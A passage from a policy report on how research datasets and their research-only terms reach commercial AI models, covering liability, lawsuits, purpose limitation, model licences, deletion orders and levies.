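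The Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). That argument would be easier to defend for a model already on sale, because its developer already had a duty to assess risks. For an unreleased model, Scannell's reading fits the wording better, unless breaking into a real company counts as testing in real-world conditions. The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, and it hasn't found either company in breach.

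A ruling for the Commission would give the AI Office some authority over unreleased models, but wouldn't by itself require a developer to publish what it trained them on.

### Who can be held liable

A research dataset may pass through five sets of hands before it affects a customer, and each has different legal risks.

| Who | Possible liability | What makes a claim difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Collector, such as LAION | Copying works, or processing personal data unlawfully | Research exemptions in the EU and fair use in the US |
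| Host, such as Hugging Face | Distributing infringing files | Hosts that remove material on notice have legal protection, and a list of links contains no works |
| Funder, such as Stability AI | Encouraging or controlling someone else's infringement | Money alone rarely proves either |
| Trainer | Its own copies, any works the model memorises, misuse of personal data, breach of terms it accepted, and an inadequate EU summary | Outsiders can't see the training data |
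| Deployer, a company that builds a product on the model | Unlawful outputs, and sometimes failing to check how the model was made | It usually made no training copies |

The trainer is the most exposed in law, but the collector is often easier to sue, as in Kneschke's case against LAION.

Contracts often do not bind the company that ends up using the research material. In the lung-scan example, the university that lent the scans could sue the hospital, but perhaps not the company selling the software.

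In its December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board expects a company deploying someone else's model to make an appropriate check that the developer didn't process personal data unlawfully. A clinic could ask for its software's provenance on that basis, but if the software runs on a frontier model, the clinic would probably receive the same public summary as everyone else. Under the AI Act, a deployer that heavily modifies a model can become its provider, but it then has to report only the data it added.

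### What lawsuits have revealed

American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents before trial, a process called discovery. It has produced more specific information than any disclosure law.

Books3 is the clearest case involving a research dataset. An independent developer made it in 2020 so that outsiders could build language models like OpenAI's. Meta's researchers named it in their February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model, but five months later they said only that Llama 2's data came from publicly available sources. In June 2025 Judge Alsup's ruling on Anthropic's books revealed that a co-founder had downloaded Books3 in early 2021, and that the company had later taken more than seven million books from pirate libraries. Documents in the authors' suit against Meta showed that Meta had also used a pirate library. This evidence doesn't prove that the 2026 summaries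 are wrong, because it concerns much older models.

According to the search consultant Marie Haynes, a court document in the US government's antitrust case against Google identifies the "Google Common Corpus" as the main source of training data for Google's AI. Google's EU summary, published months later, doesn't use that name. The public therefore learned something about Gemini's training data from a lawsuit about search engines that it hadn't learned through the law on AI transparency.

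Discovery has serious limits for finding research material. A plaintiff must first persuade a judge that the claim is plausible, which the writers who sued Adobe couldn't do. Judges usually keep the documents confidential unless they become part of a ruling or a public filing. Lawyers search for their own clients' books and articles, so nobody looks for a university's dataset or a hospital's records unless the university or hospital sues. Patients are in the worst position, as Dinerstein's case shows. He knew which hospital had given his records to Google but couldn't establish harm, so his case ended before Google might have had to explain how it used them.

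### How much came through research exemptions?

No public record shows what research material is in any frontier model. The large sources that developers have acknowledged, such as Common Crawl, their own web crawls and print books that Anthropic bought, didn't need a research exemption under American law. This suggests that exempt material is a small part of the total by volume, but that inference is based on what companies chose to disclose.

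Volume is also a poor measure. The health records behind Foresight cover 57 million people and contain at most about 10 billion events. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If each event took one token, the records would make up less than 0.1% of a training set that size.

Small datasets can also matter a great deal to a model's abilities. Developers often finish training on supervised datasets, which are tiny compared with the web. The Data Provenance Initiative found research-only or non-commercial terms on nearly a quarter of these. The EU summary doesn't show whether the "specialized datasets" that Anthropic took from GitHub and Hugging Face include any with such terms, or whether its staff checked every licence and excluded them.

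## Which safeguards would keep research terms attached to the material, and at what cost?

A developer that ignores the terms on a research dataset seldom faces consequences, because the people who set the terms rarely find out. Safeguards can act at four points: when someone obtains the material, while they work with it, when a model or file leaves the project, and after a breach. Payment schemes instead allow commercial use and charge whoever profits from it.

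### Control at entry

Data holders have the most control before they hand anything over. UK Biobank uses that control when it reviews applications, and the alternatives to broad consent would give volunteers some of it. Reviewers cannot assess commercial plans that an applicant leaves out or makes later.

Website owners have a cruder tool, the instructions they give crawlers in robots.txt. BetaKit's *Academics, nonprofits caught in middle of data consent fight*, a 2024 Canadian news report, describes the Data Provenance Initiative's study of 14,000 web domains. The Initiative found that in the year to April 2024, owners had put AI-specific restrictions on 5% of the data in three widely used training datasets, and on 25% of the most important sources.

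Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, though in the EU it can count as a copyright opt-out. The file also lists crawlers by name and can't specify permitted purposes. Shayne Longpre, who leads the Data Provenance Initiative, told BetaKit that an owner can't use it to allow only non-commercial use. A newspaper that wants to keep its articles away from AI companies may therefore block Common Crawl too, which also keeps the articles from academics who use the archive.

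Libraries and museums face a similar choice, because they designed their online collections for people who look at one item at a time and now get requests for everything at once. Open Future's *Impulse paper* proposes differentiated access instead of the same terms for everyone, so that a museum could treat a historian and a bulk downloader differently. This would only work for material that isn't already freely available elsewhere.

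Recipients can also check the material themselves. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research body, checks a dataset for unworkably restrictive terms and ethical problems before using it, and asks for any permission it needs. The licence shown on a dataset often omits the terms on its sources, so a careful check takes a lot of staff time, and a competitor can save money by skipping it.

### Binding a model to its purpose

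Suppose psychiatric patients let a university hospital record their voices so that researchers can improve diagnosis. The researchers anonymise the recordings and train a model that estimates from a voice whether someone is depressed. They then sell the model to an insurer, which runs it on calls to its hotline.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, use this invented case to argue that European law has a gap. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR doesn't restrict its sale. It does apply when the insurer scores a caller, but callers may have to consent to get a policy. The patients can't protect the callers by withdrawing, and the callers had no say in the research. Better anonymisation doesn't help, because the harm comes from what the insurer can use the model to infer about other people.

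Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a lawyer, want to apply purpose limitation to models. Developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which somebody collected the training data. Anyone training on a dataset, even an anonymous one, would have to prove what those purposes were. The obligations would come in stages:

1. The developer traces why its training data was collected and checks that the model's purpose fits.
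2. It assesses what else people could do with the model, including things it doesn't intend.
3. If those include high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, it registers the model in a public database.
4. Before publishing the weights of a registered model, it waits for a regulator's permission. The regulator may insist on hosted access instead, which means that outsiders can query the model but can't download it.

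Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest the EU's AI Office as the supervisor. The registered purpose would also bind later users, including those who downloaded the model for free.

The proposal would stop an insurer from using our hospital's lung-cancer model to set premiums. It is less clear whether a company could sell the model to clinics. It could if the purpose is medical care, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also write that models derived from data used under the GDPR's research rules should stay within research. Taken literally, this would keep the model out of clinics. They can hardly intend that, since they support medical AI.

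Others have argued that developers can't know every purpose when they design a system. The *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) mentions this argument but still recommends limiting systems to purposes that people were told about. That could work for a cancer detector, but a general-purpose model learns from thousands of datasets collected for different reasons, and there may be no purpose that fits them all. A regulator would have to prohibit such models or accept a purpose as vague as "assistance", which would limit nothing.

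Enforcement would also depend on developers' honesty. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise the AI Act for letting developers classify their own systems, but their scheme also lets developers decide whether a model needs registering. In an interview for heise online's *AI models*, Ruschemeier said that models are easier to regulate than datasets because they need a certain infrastructure. This is true of the largest models, but Delphi-2M would run on a laptop.

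She also said there is no constitutional basis for regulating anonymised data in general, because legislators have to justify a restriction by showing the potential for harm. This suggests the simpler approach of banning the harmful use, whatever the model's origin. An insurer could train its own depression model on its customers' calls, and purpose limitation might not prevent it, since the purpose would match. A ban on scoring callers this way would cover both models, and a regulator could check compliance without tracing any training data. But legislators would have to anticipate the harmful use.

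The European Health Data Space will test some of this from 2029 with its list of forbidden purposes. However, Ruschemeier doubts that anyone can control what happens to anonymised data once a permit holder passes it on.

### Licences that follow the model

Output checks apply when files leave a controlled system, and the three policies on weights determine which models may leave. Once a model has left, its maker has to rely on a licence.

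A dataset's maker can write licence terms that also cover models trained on the data. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) proposed a menu of such terms, the Montreal Data License. Someone with its "research" rights may use such a model only for research, and may not give third parties access to it. Selling the model's output and selling the model itself are separate rights. If the makers of LAION-5B or CommonPool had chosen such terms, their advice against commercial use would have been a binding condition, at least for people who accepted the licence.

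Developers can use a model's licence to restrict commercial use, as the SHARE models' developers did. The team, led from Erasmus University Rotterdam, relied on the EU research exception. Authors and publishers had complained to the team that commercial developers were exploiting open-access scholarship. The team rejected the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and prohibited commercial use and distillation so that no company could put a paywall in front of work that scholars had made free.

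The team also restricted text generation, partly because publishers feared that students would use the models to cheat. Its interface generates no text and instead highlights the words in a scholar's draft that the model found least expected. *SHARE* reports that the models reproduced only standard headers and disclaimers when the team prompted them with passages from their training data. A company would therefore learn little about individual articles from the models, though it might still want their command of academic English.

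Breaches would be hard to notice. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them privately and train another model on the output, and the university keeps no record of what they ask. Featherless' *SHARE-14B-Base-2604* (2026), a page on a commercial hosting service, lists the larger model under "text generation" while noting the ban on commercial use. The label may be automatic, and the listing doesn't prove a breach, but the team would have to investigate every such page to find out whether the terms had been broken.

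Only the university could sue over a breach of the licence. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, and if it doesn't, the licence binds only those who accepted it.

Limiting access to approved researchers did not keep Meta's LLaMA model under its research terms. Meta gave them the weights for non-commercial use in early 2023. Within about a week someone had posted the weights on an internet forum, and Meta's takedown notices didn't get them back. A Dutch university would have fewer lawyers than Meta to enforce its terms.

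Still, a research-only licence probably deters established companies. A firm that sells software to hospitals, or that wants to be bought, has to show that it owns or has licensed what it sells, and a buyer's lawyers would spot a model licensed only for non-commercial use. The terms are least effective against anonymous users and firms that don't expect anyone to check.

Universities can also choose milder terms. Vytautas Magnus University's *NewGenLTU Open RAIL-M License* (2026) covers models from publicly funded Lithuanian projects. The university wrote it partly because of limits on how it could use the underlying datasets, and intends it to support open but responsible reuse. Without a legal duty to pass on research terms, each team decides whether to do so, and another team may choose the MIT licence instead.

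### Deletion orders

If a company has already trained a model on data it shouldn't have used, it still benefits from that data after deleting it. A deletion order, which lawyers also call algorithmic disgorgement, requires the company to delete the model too.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, first used the remedy in 2019 against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The case concerned Facebook users' data that Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had collected through a quiz app he had presented to Facebook as academic. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order covered algorithms or equations that "originated, in whole or in part", from the data. Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt in 2018, so the order had little practical effect on it.

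The second case involved a working business, Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app and had used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. In January 2021 the FTC gave it 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed even partly with data it had obtained illegally.

The FTC did not require deletion in a similar case in 2026. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid had given nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The FTC alleged that OkCupid set no contractual limits on their use. The FTC's settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match forbids them to misrepresent their privacy practices but doesn't mention the models. Clarifai, which the FTC didn't accuse of wrongdoing, said in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and every model trained on them. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid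 user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai didn't answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. Clarifai had held the photos for almost 12 years, so they had probably lost much of their commercial value.

Law360 reported that on the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures", but said it was still possible.

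Deletion is easiest to justify when one company built one model mostly from the disputed data. It would be harder to justify if a developer had trained a frontier model on 10 trillion tokens, of which 100 million came from a hospital's notes without permission. The notes would be 0.001% of the total, but an order worded like the one against Cambridge Analytica would cover the whole model. It would also be unclear whether the order covered later models trained on that model's output, and no order could recall weights that thousands of people had downloaded.

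Wilf-Townsend (2024), in *Ordering Model Deletion*, argues that deleting a model is likely to be a disproportionate remedy in cases such as *The New York Times*' suit against OpenAI. His later article on the subject reports the argument for deletion, that the threat of losing a model deters misuse better than the threat of losing data. But the threat is less believable the more people depend on the model. A start-up with one product could lose everything, while a large developer could expect to pay and carry on.

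Anthropic's settlement with book authors fits this pattern. Andrews reports in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* that the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and delete the files it had taken from two pirate libraries. It kept its models, although the judge's ruling that training was fair use also explains that outcome.

European regulators could go further and order the erasure of a whole model, according to the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion on AI models. The NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian law school's blog, points out that the GDPR's right to erasure wasn't designed for machine learning and that the regulation makes exceptions for disproportionate effort.

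Machine unlearning might be a less drastic option. It adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of particular data without retraining it from scratch. It is hard to prove that the information has gone, since the model may only have stopped producing it in response to the prompts testers tried. *Position* (2025), a paper on unlearning and AI regulation, accepts that the technical hurdles are serious but argues for developing the method as a compliance tool. Until researchers manage that, the dependable way to remove data is to retrain the model without it, which for a large model can cost as much as the original training.

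### Payment and benefit sharing

Legislators could allow commercial use of research material and charge for it, instead of trying to keep the material inside research. Germany has done something like this for private copying since 1965. People may copy music and books for themselves, manufacturers pay a levy on copying devices, and collecting societies distribute the money.

In December 2025 a committee of India's commerce ministry proposed a royalty scheme for AI. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and copyright owners couldn't refuse, but developers would owe royalties once they commercialised their systems. This suits work that begins in a university, because researchers would pay nothing until a company built a product, and the company would then pay. Nobody would have to prove whether the company had used LAION's list or scraped the web itself.

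The EU has moved away from charging for research uses. Germany required payment for text and data mining for research from 2018, but dropped the requirement in 2021 when it implemented the 2019 copyright directive. A European levy on commercial AI training would probably require amending the directive.

Levy revenue is hard to distribute. If a developer earned €10 billion a year and paid a 1% levy, and its training data held 100 million works, each work would earn €1 a year. Paying by popularity would give more to well-known authors and almost nothing to a photographer like Kneschke.

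Many owners also want to be able to refuse. Kochetkov (2025) reports in *Who Owns the Knowledge?* that 88% of the more than 11,500 responses to the British consultation favoured requiring licences in all cases, while 3% favoured the opt-out system that ministers then preferred. This shows how firmly copyright owners oppose giving up control, but Kochetkov goes too far in seeing something like a public mandate, since people with a stake are more likely to answer a consultation.

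For health data, payment could go to the health service. In 2000 the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an international body of geneticists, recommended that companies give 1–3% of their annual net profit to health care or humanitarian work. Companies were free to ignore the recommendation.

Sensyne Health, a British company, instead gave NHS hospital trusts shares and a part of its royalties in return for anonymised patient records. In 2022 it nearly ran out of money, its shares lost almost all their value and it left the stock market. Trusts that had accepted shares bore the risk of a business they didn't run. Free use of the product, which Moorfields asked for, is a safer return, but it too depends on the company finishing the product.

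None of these payments keeps research terms attached to the material. A volunteer who objects to insurers using their data would object just as much if the insurers paid.

### What tighter terms would cost

Large companies can pay for permission more easily than universities can. At the rate in the Cambridge University Press calculation, an ordinary licence for 10,000 books would cost about $350,000. That is a lot for a research group, and a publisher may not bother to negotiate with one. Anthropic's settlement came to far more, about $3,000 a book or $30 million for 10,000 books, but that was compensation for piracy.

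Restrictions on the web have a similar effect. Longpre told BetaKit that they hit hardest at web archives, academics, non-profits and small companies that can't afford complex crawlers. The largest companies can buy the best data, and may keep collecting the rest if courts let them. Roxana Sultan, the Vector Institute's chief data officer, said that restrictions were "very visible" to her organisation. These are two people's accounts from 2024, and neither measured how much research had stopped, but the mechanism is plausible.

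Canada has no equivalent of Article 3 of the EU directive, which overrides contract terms that forbid research mining. The Canadian evidence is therefore a good argument for research exemptions and against access restrictions that apply to researchers and everyone else alike. It is a weaker argument against rules on what leaves a project, because those rules apply only after the researchers have done their work.

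Closing datasets would also deprive outsiders of their best means of checking them. David Thiel, Kneschke and the YouTube creators all relied on published lists, as did Hong and colleagues when they found personal documents in CommonPool. Private collections may be worse, and outsiders cannot inspect them. Holders could give auditors access on special terms, but they could then refuse auditors they expect to be critical.

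Purpose limits could also rule out valuable uses that nobody foresaw. The scientists who founded the Protein Data Bank in 1971 couldn't have listed AI among its purposes, yet both AlphaFold and its academic rival depended on the archive being open to any use.

The claim that openness helps small developers is less convincing for health records. Ruschemeier told heise online that only the largest companies have the computing power and expertise to turn such data into powerful models quickly, so they benefit first. Germany's health minister said in late 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were already queuing for the country's research data. If large companies gain an advantage whether data is open or restricted, competition isn't a strong reason to choose either, and the loss of outside scrutiny is the more serious drawback of restriction.

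The safeguards also differ in which of the four routes from research to company they can affect.

| Safeguard | Public release | Licence or sale | Shared funding or staff | In-house research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access review and consent choices | No effect on copies already public | Works if the holder must approve later transfers | Works if the applicant names its partners | Works if the company needs the holder's data |
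| Output check | Stops records, less reliable for weights | Stops records, less reliable for weights | Weak if the company's staff are approved users | Applies only in the holder's system |
| Purpose limitation for models | Would bind every user, but breaches are hard to detect | Would bind seller and buyer | Would apply whoever paid | Depends on the company registering its model |
| Licence on the model | Deters established firms, hard to enforce against others | Strong, since the parties know each other | Depends on the partners' contract | None, since the company sets the terms |
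| Deletion order | Can't recall copies | Can reach a known buyer | Can reach a partner that holds the model | Can reach the company if a regulator finds out |
| Levy on commercial use | Covers anyone who sells a product | Covers the buyer | Covers the company | Covers the company |
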